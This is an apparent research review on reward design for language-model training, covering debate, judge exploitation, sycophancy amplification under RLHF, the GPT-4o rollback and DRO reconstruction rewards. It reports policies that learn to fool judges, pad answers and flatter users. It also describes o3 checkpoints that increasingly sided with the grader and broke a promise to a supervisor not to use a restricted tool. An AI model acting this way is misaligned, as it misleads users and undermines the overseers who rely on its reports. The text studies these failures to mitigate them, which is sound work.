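Debate training has two models argue for opposing answers and rewards the one that convinces the judge. A misleading argument is riskier when an opponent can point out its flaws. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Language-model judges answered more accurately when they judged debaters trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not bring the same improvement.

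The questions in the debate experiment had known correct answers, so an opponent could show that a claim was false. Two versions of a chapter may both be good, and a skilled debater could win by criticising a sensible choice. The experiment doesn't show whether debate would make rewards for stories or personal advice harder to exploit.

### What a stronger judge would leave unsolved

A stronger judge makes fewer marking errors, but a policy can still learn to fool it. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 92% of criteria when marking responses from an untrained model. Liu, Yu and colleagues' small Llama policy trained for about 1,100 steps against a judge modelled on GPT-OSS-120B, and learned to fool GPT-OSS-120B itself, which served as the gold judge.

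Answer length can also remain a problem. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their only judge, 97% of the trained policy's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 4.2% before training. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, the policy scored 0.208 on HealthBench, below the untrained model. A length penalty worked better than a stronger judge in this study. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314.

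Some crude weaknesses disappear in particular models, but larger models don't reliably avoid them. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a Qwen judge with 35 billion parameters accepted one kind of empty answer on 84.7% of problems, while a newer one with 27 billion accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5%. Even a judge with no such weaknesses would reward the wrong answer if the rubric omitted something important.

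### What a fixed withheld text rules out

A likelihood reward based on a withheld text rules out some of these failures by construction. No judge grades the policy's output, so claiming to be correct doesn't raise the reward unless the claim happens to make the withheld text more probable. The text is fixed, so the policy can't redefine the task. The reward also doesn't depend on a list of criteria, which a developer could leave incomplete.

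These protections depend on how the reward uses the text. All the judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiment could see the correct answer, but the policy still learned to produce worthless answers that several of them accepted. A judge shown a real chapter would be vulnerable to the same exploit. Scoring the chapter's likelihood removes the need for a judge's verdict, but the policy can still exploit the scoring model, for example by priming it with a general literary style. Rewards with an exact check, such as the paragraph-ordering task, avoid this problem.

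A reconstruction reward can also miss errors. If a plan for a historical novel contains a false date that has no bearing on the withheld chapter, the reward may not change. The withheld text shows only what one author wrote, so it provides no direct penalty for mistakes that the author had no reason to mention.

Scoring against a withheld text also doesn't prevent easy gains from offsetting an important failure, because log-likelihood is a sum over tokens. Suppose a vague plan raises the log-probability of 1,990 ordinary tokens in a chapter by 0.01 each, for a total of 19.9. The plan could lower the log-probability of the ten tokens that reveal the murderer by 1.9 each, and the chapter's log-likelihood would still rise by 0.9.

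## Whether human text limits drift and sycophancy

A developer might choose a reconstruction reward in the hope that human writing will keep the policy from learning to flatter. Call the reasoning behind this hope the anchoring argument. It has four premises:

1. Preference data favour answers that agree with the user.
2. Optimising a reward learned from those data amplifies the bias.
3. A policy scored by log-likelihood does best by matching how people actually wrote, so it gains nothing by agreeing more often than they did.
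4. The people who wrote the withheld texts were not trying to please this user or this judge.

The mathematics of amplification and log-likelihood scores is sound, but it depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real training, and nobody seems to have tested the conclusion.

### Whether raters prefer agreement

The main evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing human choices. People were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means training against a reward model learned from such choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that the preference remained after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

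Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters may favor agreeable answers. An agreeable answer may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and think the agreeable answer is correct. The second effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot. They did not test this conjecture.

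They did test how often reward models learn the preference. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, language models wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

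So these reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, and the premise holds only for a large minority of them. That figure is uncertain because the two sets of instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length.

A policy can also become sycophantic by training on preference data in which no answer looks sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3, an open model, more than doubled during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), most of these pairs match an answer from a strong Qwen model with one from a weak Qwen model, so no human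 rater chose between them. A language model checking the pairs found no clear sycophantic signal, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly. The difference in sycophancy between the model that wrote the preferred answers and the model that wrote the rejected ones did predict how sycophantic the trained model became.

### From a 60% preference to 98% agreement

Shapira and colleagues treat training as a trade-off in which the policy $\pi$ maximises

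$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\tau\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $r$ is the learned reward, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the starting model and $\tau$ the strength of the KL penalty. (They use $\beta$ for $1/\tau$.) The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for $r$, which gives $r=\tau\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}})+\tau\log Z$. Substituting that into the trade-off turns it into

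$$\tau\log Z(x)-\tau\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

If raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. With a KL strength of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.405/0.1}$, which is $1.5^{10}$, or about 57.7. A starting model that agrees half the time has odds of 1, so the optimal policy has odds of about 57.7 and agrees about 98% of the time.

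| KL strength | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Agreement, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |
| 0.04 | about 25,000 | over 99.9% |

With a penalty of strength 1, the policy agrees exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement, and with a weaker penalty it agrees more often. This holds if training uses the raw reward. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so if agreement were the only difference between rollouts, a 51% preference would produce the same advantages as a 90% preference.

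Real answers differ in many ways at once, and Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition for the general case. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\tau}\big)}{Z}$$

Sycophancy rises if this covariance is positive, meaning that the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have larger values of $e^{r/\tau}$ than its other answers. In the example, dividing the covariance of 14.2 by $Z$, which is 29.3, gives the rise of 48 percentage points. When the KL penalty is strong, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than corrections.

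The starting model also affects the result, because training can only reweight answers that the model already gives. The same reward and penalty raise agreement to 37% in a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time, but only to about 0.6% in one that starts at 0.01%.

More optimisation doesn't always increase sycophancy. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, which are excellent, score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, so it rises when the KL strength is 2. At a strength of 1 or below, which allows more optimisation, the excellent corrections outweigh that advantage and agreement falls. Raters can also prefer agreement in most comparisons even when its average reward is lower. For example, if 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, and the other 10% are dangerous and win only once in 10,000 comparisons, agreement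 wins 63% of comparisons but has a mean reward 0.16 lower than that of corrections.

To check whether the reward gap predicts behaviour, the researchers had an SFT model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This supports the predicted direction, although choosing among finished answers involves no training. They also found that one model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from.

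Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\tau\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over answers that correct the user. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.405, which cancels the gap exactly and leaves agreement at 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the corrected policy stays closest to the ordinary optimum. They haven't trained a model with the correction. A developer would need to know when the user is wrong and have a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy might learn to evade. The correction also leaves in place any sycophancy the starting model already had.

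### Where sycophancy appears in training

That last limitation may be serious. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user argues against it. The Perez tests measure how often it sides with the user's opinions. ELEPHANT measures flattery in personal advice, such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

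| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
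| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increases came during SFT, which raised the ELEPHANT scores by 27 to 35 points. This is a problem for the anchoring argument, because SFT maximises the log-likelihood of existing answers, which is the kind of score that is supposed to protect against sycophancy. Part of the increase may come from how the models were tested, since base models received a different prompt format and ELEPHANT counted only their coherent answers.

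The results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning against a learned reward, because all three models used DPO or a similar method for preference training. The study doesn't show what thousands of updates against a preference model would do. OLMo 3's largest rise on the Perez tests after SFT came in the last stage, which used verifiable rewards.

The modest rise on SycEval during OLMo 3's preference training also seems to conflict with the finding that the model's sycophantic agreement more than doubled. The tests may measure different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of five model families on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt included someone's claim about the answer. Every base model already deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor than to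 an unreliable source. In the other, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or an alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained model changed its answer more often than its base model did.

Yao and colleagues also show why the share of changed answers can mislead. Suppose a user's claim shifts a model's log-odds by 1.5 towards a wrong option. The model will change its answer if the correct option led by 1 but not if it led by 2, even though the claim had the same influence in both cases. Post-training makes models firmer in their answers, so a trained model can change its answer less often even if it gives the user's claim just as much weight.

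These studies don't establish that learned rewards are the main source of sycophancy. Backing down when a user objects without giving a reason seems to come largely from post-training, but agreeing with a claim in the prompt begins before post-training.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 changed several rewards at once. OpenAI says it combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The company believes the new reward based on users' ratings helped weaken the main signal in this mix, which had been limiting sycophancy.

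A modest change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement 0.8 higher than corrections. With a weight of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, corrections score 0.24 higher overall. If the initial model agrees 50% of the time and the KL strength is 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 8% of the time. With equal weights, agreement scores 0.15 higher and the optimal policy agrees 82% of the time. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

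The rollout began on a Thursday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Some expert testers had said before launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results from users. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

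The episode fits the claim that user ratings favour agreement and that optimisation can amplify this. It also weakens the case for human text as the remedy, because some other reward had apparently been restraining sycophancy, and OpenAI does not describe that reward as a comparison with withheld text. The company also says that user memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse, so the rewards may not explain all of the behaviour.

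### Learning to side with the grader

A policy might also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader wants. The difficulty in measuring this is that a policy that serves the grader and one that serves the user behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards one style of code and the users or developers prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

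$$\text{rate}(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $G_f$ means that the grader prefers style $f$, $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other party prefers its opposite, and the rate is how often the model writes in style $f$. If a model uses the style 80% of the time when the grader likes it and 30% when the other party does, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

The researchers applied this to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices between parties other than the grader changed much less.

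In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed the tool to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a test that gave models an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

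The method worked on models whose preferences the researchers already knew. They had trained three models, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, and on short coding tasks each model showed the largest gaps in favour of its own target. But the o3 results cover one training run and mostly coding tasks, and they don't measure flattery. A model that sides with its grader would flatter users only if it believed the grader rewarded flattery.

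Replacing a judge with withheld text might not prevent this habit, because a likelihood scorer is also a grader and a policy could learn to work out what raises its score. The anchoring argument therefore depends on whether the score still rewards the right behaviour once the policy optimises for it.

### Why a log-likelihood score has a stopping point

Imagine a forecaster who reads a message containing an opinion and predicts whether the author of a real reply agreed with it. In 30% of such replies, the author agreed. The forecaster gives a probability $p$ to agreement and receives the logarithm of the probability given to what the author actually did. The expected score is

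$$0.3\log p+0.7\log(1-p)$$

A forecast of 30% scores −0.611, compared with −0.765 for 10%, −0.693 for 50%, and −2.74 for 98%. The derivative is $0.3/p-0.7/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p=0.3$, so 30% is the best forecast.

The same holds for any number of possible texts. Let $q$ be the distribution of what authors write and $p$ the forecast. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log p(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log q(y)]-\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

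The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, so the best forecast is the one with the smallest divergence. Because $\log t\le t-1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t=1$,

$$-\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\le\sum_y q(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}-1\right)\le 0$$

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast equals $q$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Weakening the KL penalty under a learned reward can keep pushing agreement towards 100%, whereas more optimisation under the log score moves the forecast towards 30% and no further.

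Some reconstruction rewards lack this stopping point because they don't use the plain logarithm. If the reward is the probability itself, as in VeriFree, the expected score is $0.3p+0.7(1-p)=0.7-0.4p$, so the forecaster does best by saying 0%. If 60% of authors agreed, the best forecast would be 100%, so this reward trains a model to exaggerate whatever the majority does. RLPR's average probability has the same problem when the texts differ in a single token.

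Even a sensible fix to the logarithm can remove the guarantee. Ranard stops a token's log-probability from falling below −2, which reduces the penalty for overconfidence. If agreement depends on one token, a forecaster who says 0% gets an expected score of $0.3\times(-2)$, or −0.600, slightly better than the −0.611 for an honest 30%. VR-CLI's thresholds also break the guarantee, because they turn the improvement into one of four fixed rewards.

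Human authors must also choose the text that the reward scores. When Yoon and colleagues added a confidence reward, a bonus for the likelihood of the policy's own responses, response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10 and responses more than tripled in length.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the distribution that the score evaluates. In VR-CLI, that distribution comes from Gurung and Lapata's frozen generator, not from the policy that writes the plans. Ranard similarly says that under his own score, a chain of thought would change only to the extent that different reasoning led to a more useful forecast.

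A frozen generator can even turn a proper score into an incentive to agree too often. Suppose 30% of authors have a character give in during an argument, and the policy can write only two kinds of plan. After one, the generator gives this outcome a probability of 5%. After the other, it gives 60%. The expected log scores are

$$0.3\log0.05+0.7\log0.95\approx-0.93\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.3\log0.6+0.7\log0.4\approx-0.79$$

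The policy gets the highest expected reward by always writing the second plan, so its characters give in twice as often as they do in the real books. Mixing the plans could bring the average rate down to 30%, but it would lower the expected reward.

Methods in which the policy scores itself come closer to the guarantee. The log-probability reward that Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested includes an SFT term, so with enough data and capacity, the policy would do best if its answers after each chain of thought followed the same distribution as the human writers' answers. But this reward did no better than SFT on long answers. The methods that most clearly have the guarantee may therefore offer little beyond ordinary imitation.

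The guarantee also applies only to the situations represented in training. Training a policy to predict chapters of novels does not directly make it more or less likely to contradict a user about a medical dose, so its behaviour in conversation could drift either way. To limit that drift, a developer would need to train on real replies to people who held mistaken beliefs.

How the developer samples from the model also affects sycophancy. If the policy correctly gives agreement a probability of 60% but always picks its most likely answer, it will agree every time and still seem sycophantic to the user.

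### What people actually write

Authors who wrote before a training run began can't have been trying to please its judge, but they often wanted to please somebody else. Letters of recommendation, greeting cards and replies to a friend's bad news all contain plenty of flattery, and a proper score rewards a policy for predicting that flattery at its usual rate.

The source of the text could therefore matter more than the reward formula. The ELEPHANT tests used posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was in the wrong. In one set of 2,000 posts, the community had ruled against the poster. Training on replies like these would make a policy disagree with users far more often than training on replies from a support group, though neither rate of disagreement is necessarily right for an assistant.

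A policy trained to predict human text also learns its errors and prejudices. If 20% of relevant texts repeat the myth that muscle turns into fat, the best forecast gives the myth a probability of 20%, but an accurate assistant should almost never repeat it. A log score stops the policy from repeating a common mistake more often than people do, but it also discourages the policy from dropping the mistake. The same is true of prejudiced remarks, so a developer who wants fewer of them must filter the texts or add another reward.

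Base models give some indication of what human text teaches a model, because they learn mainly by predicting it. Yao and colleagues found that these models already defer to claims in the prompt. Some of that deference is reasonable, since a professor's answer is usually better evidence than a stranger's. The models also tend to keep an answer after a bare objection, which is more encouraging for the anchoring argument. But the base models in the SycEval results abandoned between 59% and 78% of their correct answers when the user gave arguments and citations, so predicting human text doesn't reliably make a model keep its answer when challenged.

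Choosing which texts to withhold can bring raters' preferences back in. If 30% of human replies agree with the person they answer, and readers' preference for agreement gives those replies 1.5 times the odds of entering the training set, agreement in the selected texts rises to 39%. Training with a proper score would then push the model toward 39%. Optimising a learned reward with the same 1.5-to-1 preference and a KL strength of 0.1 would have a much larger effect, raising agreement from 30% to 96%, because the weak KL penalty lets training compound a preference that selection applies only once.

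Model-written references weaken the argument further. RLVRR used GPT-4o-mini's answers as references, so any tendency in those answers to agree with users became part of the target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that when one model judges another, the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and biases, and a model that writes references can pass on its habits too. The OLMo 3 results suggest that reading the answers may not be enough to catch this, since sycophancy passed from one model to another through pairs that looked neutral.

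### Whether a KL penalty would do as well

A stronger KL penalty also limits amplification. In the worked example, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 lowers the final rate of agreement from 98% to 60%. Stopping training early has a similar effect because the policy has less time to move away from the starting model. If a policy trained on withheld text were less sycophantic than one trained by a judge, this might be only because it had changed less.

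VR-CLI's experiments can't separate these explanations because they also used a KL penalty. The policy still drifted towards generic advice, so human text did not prevent every kind of drift, even with the penalty.

Unlike the other method, a KL penalty restrains every change, including improvements. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers are excellent and raters prefer those to ordinary ones 60% of the time. With a KL strength of 0.1, the optimal policy gives excellent answers about 94% of the time, but with a strength of 1, it gives them only 27% of the time. The penalty restrains shifts toward excellent answers and flattering ones alike, which fits the earlier finding that it repaired medical answers only when it was strong enough to prevent most learning.

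Because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, it also preserves that model's faults, including any sycophancy from SFT. Withheld human text could in principle correct this sycophancy by providing evidence of how often people agree. This is the best reason to expect more from human text than from a KL penalty, but the correction requires texts in which people disagree at a desirable rate and a method that trains the policy's own answers to match those texts.

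### The authors' level as a ceiling

The property that keeps the policy from exaggerating agreement also keeps it from exaggerating good qualities. If 20% of authors write excellent replies, a proper score rewards the policy for writing excellent replies 20% of the time. A judge that even slightly prefers excellent replies could push that share much higher. A policy that wrote better than every author in the collection would receive a lower log score than one that matched them, because it would assign lower probability to the real texts.

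A developer can raise the quality a model can reach through imitation by choosing only good texts for it to reconstruct. Published novels have already been selected for quality to some extent, and small models like those trained with VR-CLI had plenty of room to improve before imitation limited them. A stronger model might reach that limit sooner, and the developer would then need better authors or a judge.

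It is less clear that the author's ability limits the model when the text records something the author discovered. To predict the result of an experiment before reading it, a model may need to understand the experiment better than the author did when designing it. The ending of an equation depends on mathematics as well as on the author's style. Reasoning that helps predict such texts could therefore be useful beyond the level of any one author. This argument is weaker for advice and fiction, where much of the withheld text consists of choices that other good writers would have made differently.

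### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured sycophancy before and after training with a reconstruction reward, so the claim that such a reward limits sycophancy is untested. The closest work found, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that needs no correct answers and traditionally rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The researchers trained with GRPO and asked each question twice, once preceded by a user's opinion and once alone. But their reward involves no withheld text, and they trained each configuration only once.

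A similar test could settle much of the argument. A developer could collect questions from people with mistaken beliefs, along with real human replies, and train copies of one model on those questions with different rewards. The reward would be a preference model's score for the first copy, the log-likelihood of the human replies for the second, and the log-likelihood of another language model's replies for the third. A fourth copy, trained with plain SFT on the human replies, would show whether reinforcement learning added anything. The checkpoints compared should have moved equally far from the starting model in KL divergence, since otherwise the least sycophantic copy might be the one that learned least. Each copy would then answer new questions, with and without a user's mistaken belief in the prompt, and respond to an objection that gives no reasons. Human readers would also need to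 rate answers to ordinary questions, because a model can avoid flattery by being unhelpful.

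## Rewards that combine withheld text with a judge

Some methods use both a withheld text and a judge, so each can offset some of the other's weaknesses. One approach ranks rollouts by the likelihood of a reference answer and uses a judge to block unacceptable updates. Another uses the judge to rank rollouts and an existing story or answer to steer training. A judge can also learn what to reward by comparing expert answers with the policy's.

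### Why a long reference dilutes the signal

Most tokens in a long reference answer are about equally probable whatever reasoning the policy produces beforehand. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, inspected groups of rollouts for tens of prompts. They found that the reasoning noticeably affected the probability of only about 2% to 3% of the reference's tokens, and often fewer than 1% in legal contracts. They call the affected tokens reasoning-reflective tokens.

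Suppose good reasoning raises the probability of one such token by $\delta$, while every other token varies randomly between rollouts with a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$. In an average over $t$ tokens, the useful difference shrinks to $\delta/t$, but independent noise shrinks only to about $\sigma_0/\sqrt{t}$. Measured in standard deviations, the useful difference is

$$s\approx\frac{\delta}{\sigma_0\sqrt{t}}\ \text{ (independent noise)},\qquad s\approx\frac{\delta}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\rho}\,t}\ \text{ (noise with correlation }\rho\text{)}$$

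With a signal of $\delta=0.3$ and per-token noise of $\sigma_0=0.02$, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 1.5 for a 100-token reference to 0.75 for a 400-token one. If the noise has a correlation of 0.1 between tokens, the ratio falls from about 0.45 to 0.12. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't fix this, because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

Averaging log-probabilities makes the noise worse, because a negligible change in a very unlikely token's probability can move its log-probability between −4 and −25.

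Xu and colleagues' method, called DRO, uses a reward named R3 that gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies between rollouts:

$$r_i=\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\;\text{clip}\big(\pi(y_j\mid x,z_i,y_{<j}),\,\lambda_{\text{low}},\,\lambda_{\text{high}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z_i$ is the chain of thought in rollout $i$, and $y$ is the reference. The term $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of token $j$'s probability across the rollouts, and $\omega$ sets how much the weights depend on $\sigma_j$. The experiments used values of $\omega$ between 1 and 2. Clipping limits probabilities to a range of about 0.05 to 0.85, so small changes in the probabilities of nearly certain or nearly impossible tokens have no effect.

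For a small example, imagine a task of revising a paragraph after the paper's sections have moved. The reference is "Section 3 reviews antecedents", with each word as one token. Rollout A works out the new section number, and rollout B gives up. With $\omega=2$:

| Token | Probability after A | Probability after B | $\sigma_j$ | Weight | Clipped, A | Clipped, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.065 | 0.243 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
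| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.288 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| reviews | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.080 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| antecedents | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.220 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The plain average probability is 0.493 for A and 0.498 for B, so GRPO would reinforce giving up. R3 reverses the order, with 0.515 for A and 0.469 for B. Clipping alone would also reverse it, with averages of 0.500 and 0.465, and the weights widen the gap.

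The weights reduce dilution only modestly. A standard deviation of probabilities can't be much above 0.5, so with $\omega=2$ a token can have at most about 2.7 times the weight of one that never varies. If 3% of the tokens reached that maximum and the rest never varied, the 3% would have about 8% of the total weight. High variance also doesn't prove that a token matters. If half the rollouts lead the model to expect "reviews" and half "surveys", R3 gives that word extra weight even if either word would fit.

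### Gates that reject a whole group

GRPO reinforces the answers that score above their group's average, even if every answer is bad. On paragraph revision, Xu and colleagues saw groups in which no rollout made any meaningful change, yet the rewards differed enough to drive an update. In one run without rubrics, the policy stopped revising altogether and still received high rewards. Its outputs also became nearly deterministic, so it had little chance of discovering a useful edit later. One likely reason for the high rewards is that a revised paragraph repeats much of the original, so reasoning in favor of no change still makes most of the reference easy to predict.

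DRO prevents such updates with yes-or-no criteria. Before training on a prompt, the frozen reference model reads the prompt and the reference answer and writes up to ten essential criteria. It also checks that the reference answer meets them all. The same model then marks the rollouts, and a group has to pass two gates:

- For the coverage gate, at least one rollout in the group must meet each criterion.
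- For the consistency gate, each rollout in the top quarter by R3 must meet at least 60% of the criteria.

With 16 rollouts and ten criteria, the four highest-scoring rollouts must each meet at least six criteria. If any of them meets fewer, the whole group is rejected and causes no update, but the prompt stays in the training set. In the experiments, the gates rejected 19.6% of groups on paragraph revision, 10.4% on medical questions and 7.2% on contracts.

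A policy can't raise its R3 score by satisfying this judge, which limits the usual incentive to exploit the judge. The gates could still pass an answer that meets the criteria only superficially, and they can't correct the ranking within a group that passes.

DRO also filters prompts. Before training, the reference model scores each prompt once by the variance of the most variable tokens in that prompt's reference, and the researchers keep mainly the highest-scoring prompts. This left 18% of the paragraph-revision prompts. Training on the full set led to collapse.

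### What each part of DRO adds

Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on three datasets with long answers: ParaRev (revising scientific paragraphs), RaR-Medicine (answering medical questions), and ContractNLI (deciding whether a contract supports each of 17 statements). They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on FinQA, which has short numerical answers about finance. The first two columns below give win rates against the untrained model, judged by OpenAI's o4-mini. The ContractNLI column gives macro-F1 across the three possible labels, and the FinQA column gives the share of correct answers.

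| Reward | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | ContractNLI | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Word overlap (correctness for FinQA) | 40.8 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Average probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| Rubric score | 55.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 | – |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| R3 with gates | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 | – |
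| R3 with gates and prompt filter | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

The FinQA result in the last row uses the filter but no gates. ParaRev has about 2,400 test paragraphs, so its win rates have a sampling error of about one percentage point.

A separate test split R3 into its two parts, clipping and weighting. On ParaRev, clipping raised the average-probability result from 54.3% to 55.1%, and weighting raised it to 57.8%. On FinQA, where the references average six tokens and dilution is hardly a problem, the two parts together added only 0.3 points. On ParaRev, R3 took 96 training steps to match the best result that average probability reached in 288. But without the gates and the filter, both rewards eventually collapsed, R3 slightly earlier.

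The gates helped most on ParaRev, where they added 3.8 points and stopped the policy from leaving the text unrevised. They barely helped on contracts, whose fixed answer format is hard to capture in a rubric. The final policy met 81.4% of the criteria for unseen ParaRev prompts, up from 46.2% before training. The paper gives no such figure for R3 alone, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gates' effect.

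Adding a rubric score to R3 with equal weight worked worse than either reward alone. The ParaRev win rate was 54.6%, and the policy again stopped making revisions. This supports using the rubric as a gate, although the two versions may differ in more than how they use the rubric. Xu and colleagues describe the judgments as identical in both, but they also describe different judges for the rubric score and the gates.

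They also replaced the original references with the best of four answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The win rate fell from 63.7% to 57.4% on ParaRev and from 57.6% to 55.1% on RaR-Medicine. The ParaRev drop may not mean that human text makes a better reference, because the evaluator was told to choose the revision that best reflected the changes in the human version. That instruction would favour a policy trained on human revisions even if readers liked both policies' revisions equally. It may also inflate DRO's lead over the rubric reward.

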